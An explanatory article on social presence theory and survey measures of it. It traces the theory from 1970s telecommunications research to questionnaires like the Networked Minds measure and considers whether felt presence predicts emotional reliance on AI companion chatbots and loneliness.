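# Social presence as a measure of emotional reliance on AI companion chatbots, and whether it predicts loneliness

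## What is social presence theory, and why apply it to AI companions?

Social presence is the sense of being with another social being during mediated communication. People usually feel it strongly on a long telephone call with a friend and hardly at all when filling in an online form. John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie set out the theory in a 1976 book that compared telephones and video links with meetings in person. Other researchers later applied the idea to email, online teaching, virtual reality and robots. Researchers now also apply it to AI companions, where it bears on the worry that users come to need a chatbot to manage their feelings and the worry that they end up lonelier.

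An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. Replika and Character.AI are sold as companions, but many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT in the same way. Estimates of how many people do so depend heavily on whether a survey counts trying an app once, asking a chatbot for comfort, or thinking of one as a friend. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) put the share at 27% of American adults who use the internet, counting anyone who has social interactions with a large language model. Pew asked about particular purposes in February 2026 and found that 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) found that 35% of adults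 had tried a companion app, but only 8% were frequent users. Young people use AI companions most. Among adults under 30, Pew's shares were 20% for emotional support and 7% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). In a Gallup survey of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% had used AI as a companion, as Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

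### The telecommunications research behind the theory

In December 1970 a British minister told Parliament that his department and the Post Office, which then ran the telephone network, were paying for a three-year project at University College London. The project compared the effectiveness of sound and visual telecommunications with that of talking face to face, according to Hansard (1970), the official record of Parliament. The government was interested because it was considering moving offices out of London, and officials who could do their business by telephone or video would have less need to be near one another. By July 1973, Sir Henry Hardman had used the project's main findings in his review of that move (Hansard, 1973).

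The researchers relied mostly on laboratory experiments. John Short discussed the method's possibilities and problems in *The use of the laboratory experiment* (Short, 1972), a paper for the Post Office. Participants did a task over one medium or another, and the researchers compared their performance, their satisfaction and their impressions of the other person. The results differed by medium, and Short, Williams and Christie tried to explain why in their 1976 book, *The Social Psychology of Telecommunications*. In a passage quoted in *Social Presence Theory* (alexcornell, 2019), they attributed the differences to "a variable we call the Social Presence of the communications medium".

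They built this variable out of two older ideas about closeness. Michael Argyle and Janet Dean proposed in 1965 that two people in conversation adjust their distance, eye contact and smiling until they reach a level of intimacy that suits them. One cue can compensate for another, so people who are too close together can look at each other less. The second idea, Morton Wiener and Albert Mehrabian's 1968 concept of immediacy, concerns how psychologically close a speaker seems to the person or thing they are talking about. Speakers convey it through dress, posture, facial expression and choice of words.

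These led to the definition of social presence that researchers still quote. *Social Presence Theory and Implications for Interaction and Collaborative Learning* (Gunawardena, 1995) reproduces it as the "degree of salience of the other person in the interaction", together with the resulting salience of the relationship. Salience here means how strongly something stands out in one's awareness. The first kind of salience can occur without the second, as when a person is vividly aware of a stranger on a video call but feels no relationship with them.

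Short, Williams and Christie also made a stronger claim, that social presence is a quality of the medium itself. The more a medium transmits of a person's expression, gaze, posture and dress, the more social presence it has. Face-to-face talk ranks highest, followed by video, then the telephone, with writing near the bottom. They expected television to produce more intimacy than sound alone, other things being equal.

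More presence did not necessarily make a conversation better. On their account, people know roughly how much presence each medium offers and choose one to suit the occasion. They also recognized that some things can't be sent through any medium. One passage in the book discusses "the coffee and biscuits problem": nobody can pass a biscuit down a video link, so is it polite to drink coffee while the other person has none?

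Immediacy poses a problem for the claim that the medium alone determines social presence. Gunawardena points out that someone making a telephone call can choose to sound aloof or friendly. That choice changes the psychological distance between the speakers even though the medium stays the same. If immediacy contributes to presence, as the theory holds, then presence must depend partly on what the speakers do.

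### Medium richness and the choice of a medium

People often confuse social presence theory with media richness theory (also called "medium richness"), which Richard Daft and Robert Lengel developed in the 1980s. They ranked media by how many cues each carries, how quickly it allows a reply, how varied the language can be and how far a message can be tailored to one person. Their ranking resembles the 1976 ranking from social presence theory, but they wanted to know which medium suits which task. A rich medium helps when people could interpret a matter in several ways, as in a dispute over who is responsible for a failed project. A note is enough to announce the date of the next meeting. Media richness theory is tested by whether people choose media this way and get the task done, and it can hold even if nobody feels that someone else is present.

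The evidence that media richness theory explains how people choose media is mixed. Caspi and Gorsky studied 51 course coordinators at the Open University of Israel and found that both richness and social influence correlated with the media they chose. But richness did not correlate with how ambiguous the coordinators perceived matters to be, which is the central link in the theory. Prior skill with a medium had a meaningful effect of its own.

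Daft and Lengel's concept of richness is worth keeping as a description of the technology. A chatbot that speaks is a richer medium than one that only types, regardless of how its users feel about it. Whether users also feel more strongly that somebody is there is a separate, empirical question, and calling the voice version "higher in presence" at the start doesn't answer it.

### Walther's objection: people adapt to text

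By the early 1990s, field researchers were reporting warm friendships and whole communities on text-only networks, which should not have formed if presence came from cues. Laboratory experiments, however, kept finding text cold and businesslike. In 1992, communication researcher Joseph Walther offered an explanation that he called social information processing theory.

He argued that when a medium removes faces and voices, people who want to get on with each other put into words what they would otherwise show. Short, Williams and Christie had noticed the same thing in teleconferences, where people said "I agree" instead of nodding, and they speculated that language might even overcompensate for the missing cues. A typed message carries less social information than a minute of conversation, so impressions form more slowly, but with enough time a text relationship can become as intimate as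 one conducted in person. On this view, the laboratory findings arose largely because the sessions were short.

Walther had other reasons for doubt. He cited research in which experienced users rated email and computer conferencing as at least as rich as telephone and face-to-face conversation. He also thought that researchers had measured face-to-face talk incompletely because they coded words but not gestures. If they had coded both, the share of emotional messages might have been the same as in text.

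In 1996 he went further with his hyperpersonal model, which describes how text can produce *more* closeness than meeting in person. Writers have time to choose and edit what they show of themselves. Readers, with little else to go on, tend to fill the gaps generously, so each person responds to a flattering picture of the other.

The medium can still matter under both theories. *A Systematic Review of Social Presence* (Oh, Bailenson and Welch, 2018) stresses that when people have little time or a narrow task, the technology's features probably influence how much presence they feel. An experiment that compares voice with text in one short session therefore tests voice under the conditions most favourable to it, and its result may not apply to someone who has typed to the same AI companion every night for months.

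It is less clear how much of the hyperpersonal model applies to chatbots, since Walther was writing about pairs of people. Chatbot users still edit what they send and can still assume the best about what they don't know. But a chatbot has no offline life that its messages could make look better than it is, and users will never meet it in person and be disappointed.

### From a quality of the medium to a perception of the user

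Walther had also pointed out that the 1976 theory was unclear about whether a medium's actual characteristics change how people communicate, or whether people's perceptions of the medium do. Under the first reading, researchers could determine a medium's presence by listing its cues, but the second requires them to ask users.

Gunawardena asked graduate students at several universities to rate the medium after they took part in Globaled, a discussion conference held over an email list in 1992 and 1993. They used 17 five-point scales between opposite adjectives, with 1 as the most favourable score. The 60 students who answered in 1993 rated the list 2.00 on average for being interactive and 2.18 for being sociable, which are good scores for text alone. Globaled's moderators had spent the first three weeks on introductions and acknowledged every one. Gunawardena concluded that whether participants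 find a medium social depends more on the moderators and the sense of community they create than on the medium itself.

The figures are less positive than that conclusion. The average ratings for warm (2.95), humanizing (2.87) and personal (2.80) are close to the neutral midpoint of 3, and the average for sensitive (3.17) is slightly on the negative side. The students seem to have found the list more lively than warm. The study also had no comparison group that met in person or skipped the introductions, so it cannot show what produced the ratings.

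Gunawardena's comparisons do show how much perceptions of a single medium can vary. On the same email list in the same term, 18 students at San Diego State University gave an average of 3.33 for warmth, on the cold side of neutral, while 12 at Texas A&M gave a warmer 2.58. These groups are small, but the difference is hard to explain if the medium fixes the level of presence. One comparison appears to point the other way, but its table most likely prints one group's answers twice. It gives two successive groups from the University of New Mexico the same average on 15 of the 17 scales, and groups of 24 and 13 students would hardly ever agree to two decimal places that often.

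Most researchers have since come to treat social presence as something the user experiences, rather than a property of the medium. Oh and colleagues distinguish *immersion*, how realistic an experience a technology can produce, from *presence*, the user's subjective experience. Immersion can be measured from the equipment. They also distinguish social presence from telepresence, the feeling of being in the place a medium depicts, and from self-presence, the feeling that a virtual body is one's own. A person alone in a convincing virtual cathedral can feel strong telepresence but no social presence.

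Defining presence as the user's perception made it possible to measure by questionnaire, but it also made the term less precise. In *The evolution and influence of social presence theory on online learning*, Lowenthal (2010) complains that it is often hard to tell whether an author uses "social presence" to mean interaction, immediacy, intimacy, emotion or connectedness. Some definitions require only that the other party seem real and "there", while others require an emotional bond. The choice of definition matters for AI companions because a scale that already includes the bond will correlate with emotional reliance almost by construction.

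### From distant people to machines

The research described so far assumes a human at the other end. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University did the most to extend it to machines. In the 1990s, they repeated social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. In the best-known experiment, a computer tutored participants, who then rated its performance. They gave kinder ratings when they answered on the same computer than when they answered on a different one, much as people soften criticism when they give it in person. When asked later, they denied that they would ever be polite to a machine.

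Nass and Reeves summed up such findings in the phrase "computers are social actors". A few cues, such as language and turn-taking, are enough to trigger habits that people learned with each other. This claim differs from anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. The participants behaved as if the computer had feelings to hurt, although they did not believe it did. However, when Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2023, she found no such effect with desktop computers and suggested that people respond this way mainly to technologies that are still new to them.

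Presence researchers widened their definitions to include artificial agents. In *Guide to the Networked Minds Social Presence Inventory v. 1.2*, Biocca and Harms (2003) offered a questionnaire for use with either humans or artificially intelligent agents. In ISPR's conference proceedings, *Presence at ICA 2004* (2004), they described social presence as the feeling that "another human being or intelligence" is accessible through the medium. Oh and colleagues (2018) treated presence as important in virtual environments whether people or algorithms controlled the characters. In one study they reviewed, people who felt a stronger sense of being with a robot also found it more attractive.

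Social presence theory suits AI companions because it concerns the feeling of being with someone, which does not strictly require another person, and because a chatbot that remembers a bad week and asks about it supplies far more social cues than the machines at Stanford did. Nearly all of the earlier research, however, treats presence as something to increase. Teachers wanted more of it because their students learned better and complained less, and online shops wanted it because it was associated with trust and enjoyment, which led to greater purchase intentions. With a companion chatbot, the same feeling may comfort a person, or it may be a step towards needing the chatbot too much.

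### Loneliness, isolation and reliance

Loneliness is the gap a person feels between the social connection they have and the connection they want. Social isolation is having little contact with other people, whether or not the person minds. A student in a crowded hall of residence may well be lonely without being isolated. The Gallup survey suggests why the two need separate measures. About 93% of the young people surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few can have been strictly isolated. Yet those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than the others, according to Gault.

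Emotional reliance means needing a chatbot to manage one's feelings, with distress or loss of control when it is unavailable. Many scales call it emotional dependence. Using a chatbot often, liking it or feeling better after talking to it does not amount to reliance. In May 2026, the Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed 1,000 American companion users, and the percentages fell as the questions got closer to need. While 51% agreed that talking to AI helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset, 38% agreed that they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with it. Asked about no longer being able to talk to AI about personal matters, 24% said they would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all. Even the 24% may not be reliant, because people can miss things they don't need.

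The outcome of most concern is loneliness harm, meaning a rise in loneliness, or a fall in contact with people, that chatbot use *causes*. A lonely person who starts using a chatbot and stays just as lonely has not suffered loneliness harm, even if they score high on a loneliness survey.

### How to read the numbers

Most of the evidence on these questions comes in the form of correlations and standardised coefficients. Suppose a survey measures presence on a scale from 1 to 7 and loneliness on a scale from 20 to 80, and users who score one point higher on presence score 2 points higher on loneliness, on average. Whether 2 points is a lot depends on how widely people's scores spread. Researchers therefore re-express both scales in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread:

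β = b × (standard deviation of presence ÷ standard deviation of loneliness)

Here b is the raw difference of 2 points. If the standard deviations are 1.5 for presence and 10 for loneliness, β is 2 × 1.5 ÷ 10, or 0.30. A user whose presence score is one standard deviation above the mean will then, on average, have a loneliness score 0.30 standard deviations, or 3 points, above the mean.

With only one predictor, β equals the correlation, r. Its square is the share of variation the two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.30 means they share 9%. If both scores follow a bell curve, this correlation also means that about 60% of users in the upper half for presence are in the upper half for loneliness, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is 53% for a correlation of 0.10 and 67% for 0.50. Coefficients of the size common in psychology can therefore be real but of little use for predicting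 any one user's loneliness. When a model includes other predictors, such as age or hours of use, β measures how loneliness differs with presence among users who are alike on those predictors, and it can change considerably depending on which ones are included.

A coefficient from a single survey can't show cause, however large it is. Gallup gave this warning about its own finding on companion users, noting that lonely young people may turn to AI, AI companionship may change their social lives, or something else may explain both. Gallup also found that young people without a trusted adult outside the family were especially likely to have none of the kinds of friendship it asked about. Such people have reason both to be lonely and to try a chatbot. If there are enough of them, companion users will be lonelier than average even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Loneliness may also raise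 presence scores, since people who lack company may be readier to feel that a chatbot is really there.

Surveying the same people several times helps to establish whether social presence or loneliness changed first, though a third factor may still drive both. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, because chance then evens out the differences between the groups. But randomly assigning people to a voice or text version shows the effect of the voice, which does not by itself show that social presence produced that effect.

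### Three claims to test separately

The case for using social presence as a warning sign rests on three claims that people tend to assert in one breath.

Applied to chatbots, the 1976 theory predicts that richer media raise presence, so a chatbot with a voice or a face should feel more like company than one that only uses text. Experiments can test this directly. If Walther was right, the effect should be strongest in short encounters and fade with long use.

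One claim is that users who feel more strongly that somebody is there also rely on the chatbot more. A survey is enough to test for this association, provided that the presence and reliance questionnaires measure different things. The claim could hold even if a richer medium has no effect, because some users may feel strong presence, and become reliant, through text alone.

The claim that presence predicts loneliness harm means that users who feel more presence later become lonelier, or see less of other people, because of the chatbot. This is the hardest of the three claims to establish, since it takes measurements over time and some way of ruling out that the loneliness was there first. It does not follow from the other two, because a person might rely on a chatbot every evening and still see their friends as much as before.

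When one modest effect leads to another, the combined effect is smaller than either. Suppose that giving a chatbot a voice raised presence by 0.3 of a standard deviation, and that each standard deviation of presence raised loneliness by 0.3 of a standard deviation. The voice would then raise loneliness, through presence, by 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09 of a standard deviation. On the loneliness scale in the example above, that is a little under one point out of a range of sixty.

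## How do surveys measure social presence?

Researchers usually measure social presence by giving people a questionnaire after a conversation and averaging their answers. Many such questionnaires exist, and they have little in common beyond the name. They range from four items to more than a hundred. On some, people rate the medium, while on others they rate the conversation, the other party or even themselves. Two studies can therefore both report a rise in "social presence" even though they measured different things.

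### The four adjective pairs

The telecommunications researchers in London wanted a score to distinguish one medium from another. They used the semantic differential, a rating between two opposite adjectives such as cold and warm. They started with far more adjective pairs than they kept. In a 1972 study, Champness had 36 pairs of civil servants hold six-minute discussions face to face, over an audio link and over closed-circuit television, and then rate the media on 24 scales.

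Champness then used factor analysis to find out which ratings went together. If people who rate the telephone as cold also tend to rate it as impersonal and insensitive, a single underlying impression may be behind all three ratings. Factor analysis uses the correlations among the items to find a small number of underlying impressions, or factors, that would produce those correlations. An item's *loading* on a factor is roughly the correlation between the two. An item with a loading of 0.80 shares 0.80², or 64%, of its variation with the factor.

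Champness did not find social presence as a separate factor, because ratings of how sociable or sensitive a medium was went together with ratings of how attractive it was. Christie did find a separate factor a year later, after 36 businessmen had discussed a business problem over five media. Champness's result still matters because people may call a medium warm simply because they like it, and a keen user of a chatbot app could easily do the same.

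Short, Williams and Christie settled on four pairs of opposites to measure social presence: personal–impersonal, sensitive–insensitive, warm–cold and sociable–unsociable. People rate a medium from 1 to 7 on each pair, and an average closer to the first word in each pair means more social presence. Kreijns, Kirschner and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring perceived social presence in distributed learning groups*, call this the dominant measure. They also repeat a complaint by Lin, who had found no report of reliability or validity for these four pairs or for the 17 pairs that Gunawardena gave her students in the 1990s.

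Reliability is the consistency of a measure. For questionnaires, researchers mostly report Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how strongly the items correlate with one another and on how many items there are. When the items have similar spreads, the formula is:

α = k × r̄ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r̄)

Here k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of items. Four items with an average correlation of 0.50 give an alpha of 4 × 0.50 ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.50), or 0.80. Researchers generally want at least 0.70. Fourteen items with the same average correlation would reach 0.93, so a long questionnaire can have a high alpha even if its items correlate only moderately. A short questionnaire can also have a high alpha if its items nearly repeat each other.

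Low reliability makes real associations look weaker than they are. If a presence scale has an alpha of 0.80 and a loneliness scale has an alpha of 0.90, a true correlation of 0.30 between presence and loneliness will appear as about 0.30 × √(0.80 × 0.90), or 0.25.

### Questionnaires for online classes

In 1997, Gunawardena and Zittle wrote a scale of 14 statements for students in an online conference. One statement is "CMC is an excellent medium for social interaction", where CMC stands for computer-mediated communication. Students marked their agreement on a five-point scale. Some statements were about whether the messages seemed impersonal, and others were about the student's own comfort, for instance when introducing themselves. The total therefore combines ratings of the medium, the messages and the student's comfort.

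Gunawardena and Zittle found that social presence, an equal opportunity to participate and technical skill together accounted for about 68% of the variation in students' satisfaction, with most of that coming from social presence. A result this strong in a survey of 50 students should raise some suspicion. A student who calls the medium excellent and says they felt comfortable using it is already partly reporting how satisfied they were.

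A scale is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and even a highly reliable scale can fail to do so. Gunawardena and Zittle's main evidence for validity was that students who scored high on the 14 statements also scored high on the adjective pairs. Psychologists call this concurrent validity, or agreement with an existing measure taken at the same time. Kreijns and colleagues report Lin's objection that nobody had validated the new scale itself. Agreement with the adjective pairs is weak evidence of validity if both sets of answers reflect how much the students enjoyed the conference.

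Chih-Hsiung Tu, who also worked on online teaching, argued that four of the adjective pairs are too general for a perception as complicated as social presence, and that people may interpret the same word differently. "Sensitive", for example, can mean tactful or easily hurt, and it is not clear what either would mean for an email list. Tu also thought that Gunawardena and Zittle had left out things that affect presence, such as privacy, the topic and who will read the message.

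Tu's questionnaire had 17 items on social presence and 13 on privacy, all on five-point scales. About 300 teachers used it to rate email, bulletin boards and live chat, for example on how well each conveys feeling and emotion. Tu found five factors, with alphas between 0.74 and 0.85. Three concerned social presence (social context, online communication and interactivity) and two concerned privacy.

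Kreijns and colleagues object that this confuses social presence with things that only correlate with it. Believing that a system operator won't read your messages may help you open up, but it is not the same as feeling that someone is there. In Tu's data, presence and privacy correlated at only 0.30, and he left open whether privacy belonged in the concept. Factor analysis could not have settled the question, because it can show that the privacy items form a consistent group, but whether that group is part of social presence depends on the definition.

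Kreijns and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using five Dutch items that cover only the sensation itself. In one, students rate how much they feel they are dealing with "very real persons and not with abstract anonymous persons" during live conversations, from 1 (not applicable at all) to 5 (totally applicable). The scale had an alpha of 0.81, which for five items implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between items.

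Kreijns and colleagues then compared their scale with older ones, using answers from about 80 distance-learning students. It correlated at 0.66 with Gunawardena's adjective pairs and at 0.62 with the 14 statements, so scales meant to measure the same thing share only around 40% of their variation. It correlated about as strongly, at 0.63, with a scale of how sociable the software was, which the same team had built to measure something else. A factor analysis did support the new scale by putting the presence items on a factor of their own. The team also took the correlations as support, but they had predicted "moderate" correlations with nearly everything, and it's hard to see what pattern would have counted against them.

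Some researchers have since asked people to rate their own behaviour rather than the medium or the other person. *Creating a Social Presence Measure* describes one such questionnaire, designed to find out who has difficulty coming across as present online. Factor analysis cut it from 54 items to 23, and the final version has 21.

### From the Temple inventory to five items about warmth

The 2009 Temple Presence Inventory has 42 items in eight groups, mostly on seven-point scales. The groups cover several kinds of social presence, but also other experiences, such as the feeling of being inside the place on screen and how realistic the events seem. Matthew Lombard, Theresa Ditton and Lisa Weinstein presented the inventory at a conference of the International Society for Presence Research (ISPR), according to ISPR's *PRESENCE 2009* (2009). ISPR's *OmniPres Guide and Compendium* describes an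 earlier questionnaire that Lombard and Ditton worked on, with 103 items on physical and social presence.

On the Temple inventory, people mostly rate their own sensations during a media experience. One item is about how often they felt that the people they saw or heard could also see or hear them. Another group of items uses adjective pairs such as impersonal–personal and unsociable–sociable. This breadth suits virtual reality and television, but a researcher studying a text-only chatbot would have to drop the items about sights and sounds. A paper that reports using "the Temple inventory" may therefore have used only a small part of it.

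By contrast, commercial research uses a scale short enough to add to any survey. David Gefen and Detmar Straub wrote five items about email for a 1997 paper, and other researchers have adapted them to other technologies. *Exploring the effects of a non-interactive talking avatar on social presence* reproduces the version for online shops, which includes the item "There is a sense of human warmth in the website". Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022), in *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human-Chatbot Interaction*, changed it to "I felt a sense of human warmth in the chatbot". The other four items replace "human warmth" with human contact, personalness, sociability and human sensitivity. People rate each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

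Except for the one about human contact, these items are the four adjective pairs from 1976 rewritten as statements. The scale also inherits a narrow view of presence. *The Impact of Social Presence on the Experiences*, which studied shoppers, contrasts the broad idea that others seem psychologically present with the narrower idea that a medium feels warm, and adopts the second. Chatbot research often combines the two. *Social Presence in Human-Chatbot Interactions* (Mozafari et al., 2021) defines social presence as the degree to which a partner seems to be there and gives off human warmth and sociability. But someone can seem present without seeming warm. An angry caller, for example, is vividly present but would score low on most of these items.

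The five items are very consistent with each other. Gnewuch and colleagues report loadings between 0.75 and 0.88, which would correspond to an alpha of roughly 0.9. Some of that consistency surely comes from the wording, since all five begin with the same phrase.

Small changes in a chatbot's behavior can affect the scores. Gnewuch and colleagues had 202 people use a chatbot to look for a mobile phone plan, and the chatbot replied either at once or after a delay that averaged about two seconds. In their model, the delay raised social presence by about 0.7 points among people who had never used a chatbot and lowered it by about 0.5 points among those who had. Averaging over all users would have hidden most of these opposite effects.

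Changing the noun from "email" to "chatbot" also changed what people were rating. An email system carries messages from someone else, so people who report "a sense of human warmth" in it are describing the medium. A chatbot is both the medium and the other party, so people who agree with the item might be describing a pleasant app or a companion. A separate problem is whether such items make sense for a program at all.

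Other studies of chatbots use five items with different content. Jang, Lee and Song (2026), in *Uncanny Valley in Conversation*, had 193 Korean students take part in a scripted session with an AI counsellor. The students then rated, on seven-point scales, whether they had felt as if they were with a real person, whether the counsellor seemed to be looking at them, whether they could imagine it as a living being and whether it seemed to have real emotions. A high score on the fifth item, about becoming aware that the counsellor was not a real person, indicates less social presence, so the researchers reversed it by subtracting the answer from 8 before averaging the items. Alpha was 0.83.

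None of these items mentions warmth, and attributing real emotions to a program is already anthropomorphism. Jang and colleagues measured anthropomorphism separately, with adjective pairs such as machine-like versus human-like. They found some evidence that presence was distinct from closeness. Presence was higher when the counsellor passed on someone else's painful experience than when it claimed its own painful feelings, but ratings of intimacy were about the same in both cases. These results are averages over two versions of the counsellor, one with a photograph of a woman and one with a picture of a machine, and the pattern differed between them.

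An average of 4.5 can mean different things in two papers, even if both use five items and a seven-point scale. Participants in one study may have found a chatbot fairly warm, while those in the other may have found it fairly lifelike.

### Judging a medium and sensing another mind

*Toward a More Robust Theory and Measure of Social Presence* (Biocca, Harms and Burgoon, 2003) reviewed the existing theories and measures and proposed criteria for better ones. It criticized the adjective pairs for having people judge the medium rather than report their experience of another mind, which is what social presence is supposed to be.

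Someone who thinks of video calls as warm and personal might have just finished one with a colleague who was plainly reading email the whole time. If they rate video as a medium using the adjective pairs, they may well give it a 6 for warmth, because one bad call has not changed their general opinion. That rating misses the colleague's inattention. If they instead rate how much attention the colleague paid them, they will give a 1 or a 2.

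A telephone company that wants to know how the public sees its product can reasonably collect opinions about the medium, so this criticism matters less in that case. But explaining why one user of an AI companion feels accompanied and another does not requires knowing about each user's experience.

Kreijns and colleagues partly defend the adjectives, arguing that if social presence is a psychological sensation, the pairs could still be a valid way to report it. People often describe an encounter by describing its setting, for example by saying that a phone call was cold when they mean that the caller was. But the researcher then has to guess whether a respondent meant the setting or the encounter.

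Asking people directly about the experience has its own problems, which ISPR summarised in a statement that came out of an online discussion among presence researchers in 2000. People may not understand the questions, especially if these mention presence by name. Reflecting on the experience may change what they report. They may also guess what the researcher hopes to find, particularly if they try several versions of a system and can see the differences.

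Bodily measures such as heart rate and skin conductance avoid some of this. But they need an established link between the bodily response and the feeling, and the ISPR statement quotes researchers who saw no evidence of a good one. A natural test of the feeling of being in a place is whether people duck when a virtual object flies at their head, though it is harder to think of an equivalent for the feeling that somebody is listening.

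### How Harms and Biocca built the Networked Minds measure

The Networked Minds measure is the fullest attempt to meet the 2003 criticism. People rate what went on between themselves and a partner, and the items don't mention the medium. Harms and Biocca (2004), in *Internal Consistency and Reliability of the Networked Minds Measure of Social Presence*, started from three kinds of research on social presence. These had studied co-presence (sharing a place with a partner and being aware of each other), psychological involvement (attention, understanding and shared feeling), and the way two people's actions depend on each other. Harms and Biocca divided these into six subscales, which are groups of items that researchers score together.

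| Subscale | Sample item | Alpha | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-presence | "I noticed (my partner)." | 0.84 | 4.72 |
| Attentional allocation | "I remained focused on (my partner) throughout our interaction." | 0.81 | 4.58 |
| Message understanding | "It was easy to understand (my partner)." | 0.87 | 4.78 |
| Affective understanding | "I could tell how (my partner) felt." | 0.86 | 3.72 |
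| Affective interdependence | "I was sometimes influenced by (my partner's) moods." | 0.85 | 3.62 |
| Behavioural interdependence | "I reciprocated (my partner's) actions." | 0.82 | 4.32 |

People respond to each item on a seven-point scale. Every subscale has six items in three mirrored pairs, such as "I noticed (my partner)" and "(My partner) noticed me". One person answers both, so half of the items record what that person believes about the partner. *Networked Minds Social Presence Inventory* (Biocca and Harms, 2003), an earlier version, also included scores for symmetry. Subjective symmetry compares how a person rates their own side with how they rate the partner's. Intersubjective symmetry requires answers from both people, so researchers can check whether a person who felt noticed was actually noticed.

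Harms and Biocca began with 88 items. Five researchers in the field reviewed them, and 19 were dropped as redundant or confusing. A pilot study with 76 people gave inconclusive results but revealed more weak items, and removing these left 50. Harms and Biocca then wrote a mirror image of each remaining item and tested the resulting 100 in a larger experiment.

In that experiment, 240 students each had a conversation of about five minutes with a partner who they thought was another student but who worked for the researchers. The researchers randomly assigned each student to meet the partner in person, type to them on AOL Instant Messenger or speak to them over a webcam with Microsoft NetMeeting. The suggested topics were the partner's degree subject, how they liked college and what they did for fun. The students then filled in all 100 items.

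Harms and Biocca checked the six subscales with confirmatory factor analysis. Rather than deriving the factors from the data, as in exploratory factor analysis, researchers using this method state beforehand which items belong to which factor, then check whether the items correlate as that grouping predicts. If two items reflect the same factor and nothing else, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. The two co-presence items about noticing have loadings of 0.76 and 0.75, so their correlation should be 0.76 × 0.75 = 0.57.

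Harms and Biocca removed 64 items and kept the 36 that fitted best. Among these, observed correlations within a subscale differed from predicted ones by at most 0.18. They also checked whether the items in a subscale related in a similar way to items in the others. Six differences in this check were above 0.20, and none was above 0.24. Harms and Biocca concluded that the six factors were distinct.

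The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. A gap of 0.18 is not small when the predicted correlation is 0.57. More importantly, Harms and Biocca used the same students' answers to choose the 36 items and to test them. With 100 items to choose from, some will fit well partly by luck and may fit less well in a new group. Harms and Biocca themselves called for more tests of validity.

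### Testing the measure on media

Harms and Biocca also tested the measure's criterion validity, or whether its scores correspond to something outside the questionnaire. Nearly every theory predicts more social presence in person than through a medium, so students who met their partner in person should score higher, and they did on four of the six subscales. Co-presence averaged 5.11 in person and 4.51 through a medium, a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Attention averaged 4.93 in person and 4.44 through a medium. Affective interdependence was slightly higher in person, but the difference could have been due to chance.

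Students who sat in a room with a friendly stranger rated co-presence at about 5 out of 7 on average. A chatbot that scores 4.5 is therefore about half a point below a meeting in person, although it is 2.5 points below the top of the scale.

The measure failed a further test. The theory predicts more presence with video than with text, but the two scored almost the same on four subscales, and text scored around 0.4 standard deviations higher on the other two. Harms and Biocca suggested that the measure might not be sensitive enough to detect differences between media, or that the predicted differences might not exist or might be reversed. This kind of test cannot distinguish between those explanations, because it uses the theory to check the scale. Familiarity may also have affected the scores, since more than 95% of the students had used the text program before and most had never used the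 video program.

The paper contradicts itself about which two subscales text did better on. Every account includes message understanding, but the other subscale is affective understanding in the discussion and behavioural interdependence in the results section. The averages suggest that the results section is right. In the comparison of media, the row labelled affective understanding works out to an average of 4.77 across all 240 students, but the list of items gives averages of 3.72 for affective understanding and 4.78 for message understanding. Two other rows have the same kind of mismatch, so three labels were probably mixed up.

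With the labels corrected, the largest advantage of meeting in person was in affective understanding, at 4.25 against 3.46. Students on video scored almost the same as those who only typed (3.47 and 3.45), even though they could see their partner's face and hear their voice, which people use to read feelings.

The Networked Minds measure has since become a standard for checking new questionnaires. Sharan, Toet and colleagues, in *Measuring Quality of Mediated Social Communication*, gave people both the Networked Minds items and their own Holistic Social Presence Questionnaire after a group task on Microsoft Teams or a rival platform, Mibo. They were testing convergent validity, which is whether two measures of the same thing agree. Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)*, instead developed an instrument specifically for people's experiences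 with artificial agents.

### Two users with the same average

Many studies combine all the answers to a questionnaire into one score. With the Networked Minds measure, this can hide most of the differences its subscales were designed to show. The scores below are invented for two people who use the same AI companion.

| Subscale | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Co-presence | 2 | 6 |
| Attentional allocation | 6 | 3 |
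| Message understanding | 6 | 3 |
| Affective understanding | 5 | 3 |
| Affective interdependence | 3 | 5 |
| Behavioural interdependence | 2 | 4 |
| **Average** | **4.0** | **4.0** |

User A concentrates on the conversation and finds that the chatbot understands what they write, including how they feel. But they have little sense that anyone is there, and the exchange doesn't much affect their mood. They might use the chatbot like a diary that replies. User B has a strong sense of company, and the chatbot's apparent moods affect their own, but they are often distracted and don't feel well understood. They might leave it running in the evening to have somebody around.

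If emotional reliance depended mainly on affective interdependence, User B would be at greater risk, but a study that used the overall average would treat the two users as identical. Across many users, reliance would correlate more weakly with average presence than with the affective interdependence subscale. If reliance depended on feeling understood instead, User A would be at greater risk, and the average would again not show the difference.

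Averaging the subscales also gives them equal weight, though the theory gives no reason to think that being noticed matters exactly as much as being understood. The weighting makes little difference when people who score high on one subscale also score high on the rest. Researchers can check this by reporting the correlations among the subscales before combining them.

Reporting all six subscales separately has a drawback too, because it raises the chance of a false positive. If researchers test each subscale against loneliness at the usual 5% threshold, and none is really related to it, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26% if the tests are independent. Researchers can address this by stating before they collect data which subscale they expect to be related to loneliness and why.

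## Does a richer medium make a chatbot feel more present?

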